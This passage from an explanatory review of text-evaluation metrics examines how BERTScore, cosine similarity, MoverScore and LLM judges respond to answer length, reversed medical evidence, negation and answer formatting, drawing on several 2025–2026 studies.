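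For MPNet cosine, the d between matched and mismatched answers was about 2, the highest of any metric in the study. For BERTScore precision it was about 0.8. BERTScore precision was better at distinguishing the five models from one another, with a d of up to 0.63 and Qwen ahead of both Llama and Granite. The models' average cosine scores were within 0.6 points of each other, and no pair had a d as high as 0.1. Krishnappa and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off in which the metrics that best detect a match are the worst at ranking systems.

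### Precision follows answer length

Answer length explains the ranking by BERTScore precision. All five models had the same 50-word limit, but some wrote much longer answers than others. The next table lists the models from the shortest average answer to the longest, with their rescaled precision.

| Model | Average words per answer | Precision, matched | Precision, mismatched | Difference in points |
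|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 27.1% | 14% | 13 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 25.4% | 12% | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 19.1% | 8.0% | 11 |
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B | 32.4 | 16.9% | 6.9% | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 16.7% | 6.4% | 10 |

Ranking the answers by precision gives the same order as ranking them by length, shortest first. A candidate gets high precision if a single reply closely matches nearly all of its tokens. Falcon answered "what's the first thing you do when you wake up?" with "Brushing my teeth," and some reply probably contains almost the same words. A 33-word answer with reasons and examples has many tokens that a typical 19-word reply doesn't match well, however sensible the reasons are.

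To test this, Krishnappa and colleagues pooled the answers of all five models and fitted a single straight line predicting score from word count. They then subtracted the prediction from each score and compared the models again. For example, if the line fell by half a point per word, it would predict a gap of 10.45 points between Qwen and Llama, whose answers differ by 20.9 words on average. The actual gap is 10.4 points, so almost none of it would remain. In the study, the largest d between models fell from 0.63 to 0.09 for precision and from 0.53 to 0.11 for F1.

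If longer answers really were worse, a correction like this would remove that difference in quality along with the effect of length. The mismatched answers provide a separate check, because how well an answer fits its own question can't affect its score when it is paired with a different one. Qwen still leads Llama by about 7.6 points on mismatched answers, roughly three quarters of its lead on matched ones, so most of the apparent difference between the two models has nothing to do with how well they answered. The rest could reflect better answers, or just the greater chance that a short answer repeats some reply almost word for word.

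Subtracting the five-model average floor of 13.8% from each model's rescaled F1 gives gaps of 6 to 13 points, the range the study reports. But the floors of the individual models run from about 12% for the three with long answers to 18% for Qwen. Subtracting each model's own floor instead gives gaps of about 8 or 9 points, so the models can hardly be ranked.

The rule of keeping the best reply can't be the whole reason short answers have an advantage, though Krishnappa and colleagues attribute the advantage to it. When they averaged over the replies, Qwen's mismatched answers still had a precision of 5.6%, against −3.4% for Llama's.

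Length does not explain the gap between matched and mismatched answers, because both sets contain the same answers. The researchers tested whether the gap was larger for longer answers or longer replies. Word counts explained about 10% of the gap's variation across questions for BERTScore precision and 4% for MPNet cosine. The researchers recommend that evaluators report the lengths of candidates and references, and add length-corrected scores when one is more than twice as long as the other.

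Evidence from human labels supports the concern about length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied methods for predicting when a model's answer is wrong. Testing such a method requires knowing which answers are wrong, and researchers often use an automatic metric to determine this. One very crude method treats longer answers as less certain. It looked competitive when word overlap or embedding metrics, including BERTScore, were used to label answers as correct or wrong, but it came last when LLM judges were used. If a metric tends to mark long answers wrong, a method that rates long answers as less certain will appear to detect errors.

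Santilli and colleagues also had four people check each of 450 answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written to factual questions. Of the metrics tested, the LLM judges agreed best with these people, and their scores depended least on answer length. The questions had short reference answers and clear right and wrong answers, so the size of the effect may be different on Reddit. Still, the study shows that a metric's preference for short answers can change which method ranks first, even when people have checked which answers are correct.

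### MoverScore as a partial exception

One metric in the Reddit study, MoverScore (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019), kept most of its ability to separate the models after the length correction. Like BERTScore, it uses token vectors, but it matches them differently. It gives each token a weight, and the weights in each text add up to 1. It then moves all the weight from one text's tokens to the other's, choosing the moves that minimize the sum of each amount moved times the distance between the vectors.

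Here is an invented example with two equally weighted tokens in each text and the following distances:

| | Candidate token 1 | Candidate token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference token 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reference token 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Under BERTScore's greedy matching, both reference tokens could be matched to candidate token 1, at an average distance of 0.25. MoverScore has to use candidate token 2 as well. The smallest average distance it can reach is (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45, by moving reference token 1 to candidate token 1 and reference token 2 to candidate token 2. A candidate therefore can't score well just because one of its tokens resembles every reference token, and both missing and surplus content increase the distance.

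Krishnappa and colleagues define the score as 1 minus this cost, so it is negative when the cost exceeds 1. The models' average scores over the replies ranged from −2.1% to −0.8%, against a floor of −6.7%. The matched answers are still about 5 to 6 points above the floor, so the negative values don't indicate failure. The largest d between two models was 0.37, for Qwen and Granite, and it fell only to 0.34 after the length correction.

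This may be a genuine difference between the systems, as the researchers interpret it, but it is not necessarily a difference in quality. Qwen leads Granite by 1.3 points on matched answers and by about 0.6 points on mismatched ones. Nearly half of the lead therefore remains when both models' answers belong to other questions, which suggests that style or vocabulary plays a part. The correction removes only a linear effect of word count, so style and vocabulary can still affect the scores.

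### Three LLM judges

The researchers also gave a sample of 1,000 questions to three LLM judges unrelated to the five models: Phi-4, Gemma-3-27B and Yi-1.5-34B. They gave the judges the forum's replies only for rating faithfulness. The table shows the judges' average ratings out of 5.

| Judge | Relevancy, matched | Relevancy, mismatched | Faithfulness, matched | Faithfulness, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
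| Phi-4 | 4.36 | 1.21 | 3.20 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 | 4.59 | 1.21 | 3.18 | 1.17 |
| Yi-1.5 | 4.07 | 1.20 | 2.85 | 1.18 |

All three judges easily distinguished matched from mismatched answers, with a d of 3.2 to 3.5 for relevancy and 2.0 to 2.4 for faithfulness. Cosine similarity separated the answers about as well as the faithfulness ratings did, and it had the strongest correlation with those ratings of all the automatic metrics (up to 0.42).

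The judges also agreed closely with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.90 for relevancy and 0.85 for faithfulness. But Krishnappa and colleagues calculated it over matched and mismatched answers together, so much of the agreement must come from the easy cases, where all three judges gave a 1 to an answer to the wrong question. The alpha values are weaker evidence of whether the judges would agree on which of two sensible answers is better.

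The judges barely separated the five models on faithfulness (largest d of 0.10 to 0.16). They separated them more on relevancy (0.40 to 0.57), where the models with longer answers scored higher. BERTScore precision also ranks the models by length, but it puts those with shorter answers higher. The judges' preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, because their prompt asked how directly and completely an answer addressed the question, and a longer answer can be more complete. Across individual answers, only Yi-1.5's relevancy ratings correlated with length, and only weakly (about 0.19).

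### Does the trade-off hold?

After the length correction, the trade-off between validity and discriminative power mostly disappears in these data. BERTScore precision then separates the models no better than cosine similarity does, and it is much worse at telling matched answers from mismatched ones. MoverScore is the only metric for which the study reports both lower validity than cosine similarity and a separation between models that survives the correction.

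The results also don't establish that cosine similarity is bad at ranking systems. The study has no human ratings of the answers, so nobody knows how much the five models differ in quality. The models are of similar size and age, and the judges found hardly any difference in faithfulness. If the models are about equally good, their nearly equal cosine scores are correct. Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A fairer test would include a model that people consistently rate as worse and check whether its cosine similarity is lower.

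The high validity should also be interpreted narrowly. Questions on r/AskReddit range from breakfast habits to the meaning of happiness, so a randomly chosen answer is usually about a different subject. A metric can pass this test by detecting that difference, yet it might still give a high score to an answer that is on the subject but foolish, or that contradicts every reply. Taking the mismatched answers from similar questions would make the test harder.

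Krishnappa and colleagues suggest that cosine behaves this way because its encoder had contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. In their view, this leaves all answers on one subject so close together that the differences between models vanish, while BERTScore's encoder, which had no such training, preserves finer distinctions. They leave a direct test, which would run the same comparison with an encoder that lacks contrastive training, to future work.

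Their own numbers support only part of the explanation. The answers and replies are all on the same subject, but their average cosine similarity is only 29%, so the encoder hasn't placed them close together. The finer distinctions that BERTScore preserved were mostly differences in length.

The study doesn't discuss the training data of its MPNet encoder, Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2*. The model page lists 1.17 billion pairs of texts, of which 726 million (62%) are Reddit comments from 2015 to 2018. Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues (2019) describe such data in *A Repository of Conversational Datasets*, where each pair consists of a comment and a direct reply to it. The encoder had therefore been trained to match Reddit texts that belong together, although not on the questions from 2025. The share of Reddit pairs used in training may differ from 62%, because the developers sampled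 the datasets with different weights.

Results from 2019 suggest that this kind of training matters. Henderson and colleagues tested how often different methods could pick the true reply to a Reddit comment from 100 candidates, where guessing would succeed 1% of the time. Cosine similarity between BERT-large vectors succeeded 14.8% of the time, compared with 26.7% for TF-IDF word counts and 61.3% for an encoder they had trained on the conversational pairs. The methods also differ in design, so training can't explain the whole difference. Still, the 24-point cosine gap between matched and mismatched answers might well be smaller on text from another source, or with an encoder that had never trained on Reddit. Running the same answers through a contrastive encoder trained without Reddit data would show how much of the gap depends on familiarity with Reddit.

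## Medical conclusions drawn from reversed evidence

The mismatched answers in the Reddit study were mostly about a different subject from the question. A harder test keeps the subject and reverses the claim. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) ran such a test in *MedMeta* on medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies on one question. They chose 81 meta-analyses published between 2018 and 2025 and had language models write each one's conclusion from the abstracts of the studies it pooled, typically about 11. The published conclusion was the reference answer.

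Each model wrote its conclusions once from the true abstracts and once from abstracts with the findings reversed. The researchers created the reversed abstracts by prompting a language model to write opposite but medically plausible findings and leave the study design and methods unchanged. For example, if a study had found that a drug lowered blood pressure, the reversed abstract might report that the drug raised it.

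Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 235B) then rated each conclusion against the reference from 0 to 5. A 5 means the two are equivalent, a 3 means the main finding is there but details are missing, and a 0 means they contradict each other. The table shows the judges' average rating beside the average BERTScore F1. The models all date from 2025.

| Model | Judges, true abstracts | Judges, reversed abstracts | BERTScore F1, true | BERTScore F1, reversed |
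|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 3.16 | 1.01 | 0.855 | 0.845 |
| o4-mini | 2.79 | 1.19 | 0.835 | 0.840 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 27B | 2.58 | 0.98 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.72 | 1.03 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 2.56 | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B (DeepSeek) | 2.55 | 1.17 | 0.840 | 0.842 |

Averaged over the seven models, reversing the evidence lowered the judges' rating from 2.73 to 1.05, while BERTScore rose from 0.841 to 0.843. The false conclusions had the higher BERTScore for five of the seven models, but none of the BERTScore differences exceeds 0.010, which is about the standard error of a single average. The table therefore shows that BERTScore barely changes with whether a conclusion is true or false, but the differences are too small to show that it scores false conclusions higher.

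BERTScore also missed a smaller change in quality. The judges scored Gemma's conclusions 1.77 when it worked from only the title and its own knowledge, and 2.58 when it had the true abstracts, but BERTScore fell from 0.845 to 0.840.

Raw BERTScore spans a narrow range, because even unrelated English text can score above 0.8. Ha and colleagues don't name their encoder or report a baseline score for unrelated text, so we can't tell how close these conclusions came to that baseline. But the narrow range can't fully explain the result, because a metric sensitive to the reversal would still have scored the true conclusions consistently higher, even if only slightly.

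Ha and colleagues also conclude that the models can't recognise false evidence. The experiment only weakly supports this, because the prompt told the models to rely strictly on the abstracts and not to introduce outside knowledge. A model that followed those instructions had to write a false conclusion. The setup still works well for testing a metric, since it produces fluent text on the right subject with the wrong findings.

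### Why a reversed claim still matches

BERTScore averages over tokens, and it takes only a few tokens to reverse a claim. Suppose the reference is "The drug reduced the risk of stroke in older patients" and the candidate is "The drug did not reduce the risk of stroke in older patients". Nine of the reference's ten words are also in the candidate. Say that these match at 0.97, slightly below 1 because the surrounding words differ, and that "reduced" matches "reduce" at 0.90. The candidate's extra words, "did" and "not", have best matches of 0.80 and 0.75. With these invented cosines and one token per word:

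Recall = (9 × 0.97 + 0.90) / 10 = 0.963

Precision = (9 × 0.97 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.75) / 12 = 0.932

F1 = 0.947

A correct paraphrase such as "Stroke was less common among elderly people who took the medicine" shares only two words with the reference. If its best matches averaged 0.85 in both directions, it would score almost 0.10 lower than the false sentence. BERTScore's option to give rare words more weight would probably make things worse, because "not" is common and would count for less.

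The conclusions in MedMeta weren't edited copies of the references, so the comparison was fairer. True and false conclusions both lose points for wording that differs from the published conclusion. Both also name the same treatment, disease and outcome, and these words supply most of the good matches. A single word, such as "increased" in place of "reduced", can make a conclusion false.

Even that word may have a close match. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how encoders learn to predict or match words from the words around them. Opposites such as "increased" and "reduced" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors end up close together.

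BERTScore can also miss numerical errors. *FinNuE* (2025) tested it on financial sentences with altered figures and found that its scores depended little on how far the figures had moved. The scores often failed to rank several variants of a sentence by the size of the numerical error. A medical conclusion with the right direction but a badly wrong effect size could therefore still score well.

### Negated sentences and cosine similarity

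Sentence embeddings have the same weakness. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with the headline's negation. People had rated the paraphrase's similarity to the headline at 0.96 out of 1. Of nine encoders, eight gave the negation a higher cosine than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. The widest gap was 0.94 for the negation against 0.82 for the paraphrase.

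The headline is a worse case than most. Cao repeated the comparison on a test set of sentence pairs that people had rated at least 0.8, using a program to negate one sentence of each pair. On average, eight recent encoders gave the paraphrase the higher cosine 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The encoder in the Reddit study, all-mpnet-base-v2, did so 71% of the time. These encoders are therefore sensitive to negation, but they still score the negated sentence above a good paraphrase about one time in four.

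The negated sentence scores higher more often when the two original sentences are a weaker match. When people had rated the originals between 0.6 and 0.8, meaning roughly equivalent but with something important missing or different, the negated sentence had the higher cosine in 52% of cases. For pairs rated below 0.2, the figure was 99%. An evaluator using cosine would therefore tend to score a contradiction of the reference about as high as an answer that is mostly right but incomplete.

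Truong and colleagues give an example in which cosine similarity, computed with all-mpnet-base-v2, is higher for two sentences that contradict each other than for two that agree. "Global warming is real" scores 0.81 against "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 against "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

A single "not" has even less effect in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli et al., 2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence saying that funding "may be available" for certain grants. Using SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, the cosine similarity with the original was 0.96 when the phrase became "may very well be available" and 0.98 when it became "may not be available". The scores may reflect only the number of added words, which is two for the harmless rewording and one for the negation. This is a single example, and a mild one, since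 funding that may be available also may not be. But it shows that a threshold of 0.97 could reject the rewording and accept the negation.

Antonyms make the task harder. "The exam was not easy" means roughly the same as "The exam was difficult", but it shares more words with "The exam was easy". Cao tested encoders on SemAntoNeg, a benchmark of this kind in which the encoder has to pick the one correct paraphrase out of three. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. The eight recent encoders averaged 59%, and all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 31%.

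Cao argues that encoders put topic ahead of negation because of what developers train and test them for. Someone searching for studies on whether aspirin prevents strokes wants the studies that found an effect and the ones that didn't, so a search encoder should place both near the question. The usual rating scale for sentence similarity also rewards topic. It gives 0.2 to sentences that share only a topic and higher scores to sentences that share more details, and it has no separate rule for contradictions.

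### User stories and examination answers

Two smaller comparisons show how BERTScore behaves on other kinds of wrong text. In *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models*, Ouf, Li and colleagues (2025) needed a metric for user stories, which are short statements of what someone wants from software and why. They wrote 60 pairs of stories, 20 for each column of the table, and averaged the scores.

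| Metric | Minor rewording | Paraphrase, about half the words changed | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, BERT-base | 97 | 85 | 60 |
| BERTScore, RoBERTa-large | 99 | 96 | 81 |
| BERTScore, DeBERTa-large | 97 | 90 | 84 |
| BLEU | 90 | 65 | 56 |
| ROUGE-L | 89 | 55 | 50 |

With RoBERTa-large, stories with different meanings scored 81, which looks like a good score. The paraphrases averaged 96, so the metric did separate the two groups.

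Ouf and colleagues chose BERT-base because it had the widest gap. They treated scores of 0.9 or more as faithful, 0.66 to 0.9 as adequate paraphrases, and 0.65 or less as different in meaning. The language models they tested averaged about 0.8 on programs of up to 200 lines. With 0.60 as the floor and 0.85 as the ceiling, a score of 0.8 is 80% of the way from floor to ceiling.

The cut-offs still depend on 20 pairs per group and on what counted as "different meaning". The paper's example pairs a story about encrypted storage to keep documents secure with one about compression to save space, so the two also differ in vocabulary. A story requiring documents *not* to be encrypted would share nearly all its words with the reference and could easily score in the "faithful" band.

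The other comparison comes from Greek school and university entrance examinations. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) scored open-ended answers with BERTScore and with an LLM judge, Gemma-3-27B, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one problem for 12-year-olds, Orpheus and Hypatia have 27 candies between them. Orpheus gives Hypatia some of his, after which she has twice as many as before and he has three more than she does. The correct answer is that Orpheus started with 21 and Hypatia with 6. Llama-3.1-8B answered 15 and 12, which got a BERTScore of about 0.70 and a 0 from the judge.

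The wrong numbers, 15 and 12, are what the children have *after* the gift. The reference solution includes them as a step, so they match tokens in the reference exactly. The judge's mark was reasonable, but its explanation included the false claim that 15 and 12 satisfy none of the problem's conditions, when they add up to 27 and differ by three.

The average scores are stronger evidence than a single problem. On open-ended mathematics questions from the university entrance examinations, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-26B had similar BERTScores, 69.9 and 71.7, but the judge gave them 19.5 and 91.6. The study has no human marks for these answers, but Gemma also scored higher on the multiple-choice and true-or-false mathematics questions, which need no judge, with 87% to Llama's 61%. Across all subjects in those examinations, Qwen3-32B had the highest judge score of the four models and the lowest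 BERTScore.

### How far to trust the MedMeta judges

The contrast in MedMeta depends on the judges being right, so Ha and colleagues compared the judges' scores with human ratings. They drew 20 of the 81 meta-analyses at random and trained nine annotators with worked examples. Three annotators then rated each conclusion on the same scale as the judges. The correlation between the annotators' average and the judges' average ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on which model had written the conclusions and whether that model had the abstracts.

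The paper calls the annotators medical experts but lists no physicians among them. Three were pharmacists, two were biologists and four had master's degrees in biohealth, with an average of one and a half to two years of experience. This background may well be enough for checking whether two conclusions mean the same thing. It is less reassuring for finer points, such as whether a missing caveat would change how a doctor treats a patient.

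The sample is also small. A correlation of 0.81 from 20 conclusions has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.92.

A high correlation can hide large disagreements, so the researchers also calculated limits of agreement, the range that should contain 95% of the differences between human and judge scores:

limits = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

For Gemma's conclusions from the true abstracts, the average difference was 0.31 and the limits were −1.42 and 2.04. The annotators' score for a given conclusion could be about 1.4 points below the judges' score or 2 points above it, which is too imprecise for grading individual conclusions on a scale of 0 to 5. Averages are much more reliable, because the limits imply a standard deviation of 0.88, and over 81 conclusions random disagreement of that size would shift the average by only about 0.88/√81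 ≈ 0.1. Reversing the abstracts lowered Gemma's average by far more, 1.60 points.

The main gap in the validation is that the annotators never rated a conclusion written from reversed abstracts. They saw only conclusions that Gemma and MedGemma wrote from the true abstracts or from none. This matters because the judges' average ratings for the reversed conclusions are all close to 1, "substantially different", when a contradiction should get 0. Some reversals may have been partial, such as "no effect" in place of "a benefit", or the judges may have been lenient. The basic result holds in either case, since the ratings fell sharply for all seven models, but human ratings would show how many of the false conclusions the judges recognised as contradictions.

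### Encoders retrained for negation

Insensitivity to negation may be a fault of particular encoders that developers can train away. Truong and colleagues tried this with all-mpnet-base-v2. They had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. For "I will go to school", these might include "I will not go to school" and "I will probably go to school". Further training pulled the hedged versions towards the original and pushed the negated ones away. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the cosine between the first sentence and the emphatic agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

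| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR (search queries that differ in negation) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| M3-Counterfactual (altered biomedical statements) | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| Sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Search | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Clustering by topic | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

Each NevIR item has two queries and two documents, and the encoder has to rank the right document first for both queries. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. An encoder that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times and always fails, which explains how the original encoder could score below chance. The retrained encoder is clearly better but still fails on about six items in ten.

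The losses in search and clustering matter little to someone who only wants to compare answers with references, and the drop of about three points in sentence similarity seems an acceptable tradeoff. A less obvious drawback is that the training treats a hedged sentence like "the drug probably reduces risk" as a match for "the drug reduces risk", and that difference can be important in a medical conclusion.

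Cao avoids retraining and changes the weights of an embedding's entries instead. A cosine is a sum with one term per entry, so for each entry k one can calculate how much more it contributes to the cosine with a paraphrase than to the cosine with a negation. Averaging this over a training set and dividing by the largest average gives v_k. The entry's weight is then

w_k = exp(a · v_k) / Σᵢ exp(a · vᵢ)

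where a controls how strongly the weights favour entries that are sensitive to negation. An invented encoder with three entries, for topic, wording and polarity, shows why this can work. Let the original sentence be (3, 0, 1). The table doubles the last entry of every vector, a simpler change than Cao's formula would make.

| | Vector | Cosine with the original | Cosine after doubling the last entry |
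|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | (2, 2, 1) | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Negation | (3, 0, −1) | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Real encoders don't keep polarity in a single entry, so the gains are smaller. On the paraphrase-or-negation test, the average for the eight recent encoders rose from 77% to 82%, while the correlation of their cosines with human similarity ratings fell by one point. Weights learned from simple negations hardly helped with antonyms, raising the average on SemAntoNeg from 59% to 61%. With 200 training examples from SemAntoNeg, the average reached 74%. The weights therefore have to be learned from the kind of reversal the evaluator expects.

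Both remedies apply to sentence embeddings, and neither study tested BERTScore. A language model that processes the two texts together has an advantage that reweighting cannot provide. Truong and colleagues gave the NevIR documents and queries to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and it got 74% of the pairs right without training on negation. The advantage shrank when they asked it to rate similarity instead of choosing. On another set of sentence pairs, many with negations, its ratings had a rank correlation of 44 with the correct scores, compared with 35 for the original encoder's cosines and 56 for the retrained encoder's.

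Evaluators can check their metric with little effort by negating a sample of the references and scoring the negations against the originals. If the negations score as high as paraphrases of the same references, a high score on that data is not evidence that a candidate makes the right claim.

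## Correct answers marked wrong because of their wording

Scoring programs produce false negatives when a model answers correctly but not in the expected words or format. BERTScore and cosine similarity can also make the opposite error, crediting a false claim because it shares most of its words with the reference. In April 2026, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how much such false negatives distort standard benchmarks. They ran 36 open-weight models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 sets of questions: six multiple choice, four about a passage, and five in mathematics.

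### Extraction and matching

Benchmarks like these often prompt the model to end its response with "Final answer:" and its answer. A program then extracts whatever follows those words and matches it against the reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used exact match for the letters of multiple-choice options, ROUGE-L for answers from a passage, and Math-Verify, a rule-based checker that recognises equivalent expressions, for mathematics.

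Extraction fails if the model's output doesn't follow the format. One question about a passage on psychological identity was "What is the ISA?" Llama-3 1B correctly replied that it was Identity Structure Analysis but didn't write "Final answer:", so the program had nothing to match.

Matching can fail even when the model follows the format. Falcon-3 7B solved a geometry problem and gave the correct answer, 45, after "Final answer:" as instructed. But it put the 45 inside typesetting commands that draw a box around the number, so the program marked the answer wrong.

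Answers in words cause more trouble than numbers. ROUGE-L combines precision and recall as BERTScore does, but it counts the words in the longest shared sequence. Suppose the reference is "the Eiffel Tower" and the program accepts scores of 0.5 or more, the study's default cut-off for scores between 0 and 1. Here are two invented candidates:

| Candidate | Shared words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L |
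|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the Tokyo Tower" | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| "The landmark on this postcard is the Eiffel Tower in Paris" | 3 | 3/11 | 3/3 | 0.43 |

The wrong answer passes while the right one fails. Changing the cut-off doesn't help with this pair, because any value low enough to accept the correct full-sentence answer also accepts the Tokyo Tower answer.

### How many points the models lost

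To count the wrong verdicts, the researchers had a language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, label every response by comparing it with its reference. Eleven people independently labelled a random sample, and the model's labels agreed with 97.5% of their 3,212 annotations. A third of the 80 disagreements concerned answers that could reasonably count either way. Reading errors by people accounted for 19% of the disagreements, and reading errors by the model for 17%.

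The table shows how far the two-step program's scores differed from scores based on Nemotron's labels, in percentage points.

| Model | Type of question | Difference | From extraction | From matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | Passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | Passage | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
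| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Mathematics | −10.3 | −2.6 | −7.7 |

Gemma-3 27B followed the format on every passage question but lost 28.7 points. The researchers attribute losses like this mainly to wordy answers, which ROUGE-L penalises. Gemma-3 1B lost 12.3 points on the same questions, but a weaker model has fewer correct answers to lose credit for.

Llama-3 70B lost the most on MATH, a set of competition problems, where answer extraction failed on 92.1% of its responses. Its score therefore couldn't exceed 7.9%, although it had solved at least 73% of the problems. Larger models generally followed the format better, but extraction failed on only 18.5% of Llama-3 8B's responses to the same problems.

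Some models lose more points than others, which changes the ranking. On multiple choice, Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places out of 36, while Gemma-3 4B, an eighth of its size, rose about six. Using that ranking to choose between the two would largely mean comparing how they write the answer letter.

These differences are net figures, so wrongly accepted answers can offset wrongly rejected ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the program's score for Apertus 8B was 5.8 points too high.

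Stricter instructions are a poor remedy. When the models could give only the final answer, their average accuracy on GSM8K's school arithmetic fell from 73.6% to 43.1%, because they could no longer work through the problem first. Even the milder instruction may lower accuracy. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, the models averaged 86.7% when they could answer freely and 76.5% when they had to finish with an exact phrase from the passage.

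### An encoder that reads all three texts together

The researchers' alternative, BERT-as-a-Judge, is a classifier built on EuroBERT, an encoder with 210 million parameters. It takes the question, the candidate answer and the reference answer as one input and returns a probability p that the candidate is correct. The researchers trained it on about a million responses labelled by Nemotron. For each response, training reduces −log p if the label is "correct" and −log(1 − p) if it is "incorrect".

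BERT-as-a-Judge differs from cosine similarity in two ways. First, a sentence encoder compresses the reference into a vector without using the candidate, so it can't select the details that matter for comparing the two. In BERT-as-a-Judge, each token's vector can depend on the question, the candidate and the reference, so if a long response mentions three dates, the classifier can identify the one that answers the question and compare it with the reference. Second, the classifier learns from verdicts on correctness, whereas cosine similarity reflects whatever kind of similarity the encoder learned.

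Processing two texts together in one model is slower than comparing stored vectors, but an evaluator only has to compare each candidate with its own reference. BERT-as-a-Judge takes about 0.2 seconds per response on a laptop processor.

The next table shows the percentage of verdicts that agreed with Nemotron's labels, averaged over the 36 models. Qwen-3 14B and Gemma-3 12B are LLM judges that had no extra training for the task.

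| Question set | Extraction and matching | BERT-as-a-Judge | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 88.1 | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| SQuAD-v2 (passage) | 72.3 | 89.3 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| HotpotQA (passage) | 75.6 | 90.8 | 86.3 | 89.6 |
| CoQA (passage) | 67.0 | 88.2 | 80.9 | 90.0 |
| DROP (passage) | 77.0 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 92.5 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 73.3 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 94.1 |

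The classifier clearly beats extraction and matching on all six sets, but its lead over the LLM judges is less certain. Its training data included questions from SQuAD-v2 and HotpotQA, where it beats Gemma, but none from CoQA and DROP, where Gemma beats it. Nemotron also supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned some of Nemotron's labeling patterns. The results for Qwen-3 0.6B also suggest this. Training on the same labels raised its accuracy on SQuAD-v2 from 62.7% to 84.9%, above that of Qwen-3 14B without this training.

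Nemotron's own mistakes matter less. A verdict agrees with people if it matches a correct label or contradicts a wrong one. If A is the verdicts' agreement with Nemotron and ρ is Nemotron's agreement with people, then

agreement with people = ρA + (1 − ρ)(1 − A)

On passage questions, A averages 0.892 for the classifier and ρ is about 0.975, so the formula gives 0.872. The formula assumes that the classifier and Nemotron make mistakes independently. If the classifier instead repeated all of Nemotron's mistakes, the result would be only slightly lower, at 0.867.

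To reduce computation, the researchers also tried using the classifier only when extraction fails. On passage questions, this raised accuracy from 73.0% to 75.2%, compared with 89.2% when the classifier judged every response. Fixing extraction alone helps little because most errors on these questions come from matching.

### A metric that rejected nearly everything

The study also tested BLEURT, a metric from 2020 that predicts how people would rate a candidate's similarity to a reference. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.5 as "correct". The resulting classifications matched the labels only 15.1% of the time on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but 80.0% on AIME 2024, a very hard mathematics competition.

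A judge that rejects every answer would produce the same pattern, since its verdict is correct whenever the model's answer is wrong. This explanation is an inference, because Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude only that BLEURT doesn't generalise well to these tasks. But it can be checked, because they also report the models' average accuracy on each set, and subtracting that from 100 gives the percentage of wrong answers.

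| Question set | BLEURT's agreement with the labels | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| CoQA | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| MMLU | 37.9% | 38.0% |
| GPQA | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 80.0% | 80.2% |

For the smaller of the two BLEURT models, shown here, the columns differ by no more than 0.3 points on any of the 15 sets, so BLEURT must have rejected almost every answer, right or wrong. The 80% on AIME 2024 reflects how hard the problems were for the models answering them, not how well BLEURT judged the answers.

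A likely cause is that a long response with reasoning looks little like a reference of one letter or number. BLEURT processes the candidate and reference together, as BERT-as-a-Judge does, so joint processing alone isn't enough to prevent these errors. BLEURT's scores aren't probabilities of correctness, and 0.5 has no special meaning on its scale. A lower cut-off might have worked better, but the study reports no results for one.

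Raw agreement hides this kind of failure. Statistics that correct for chance expose it:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

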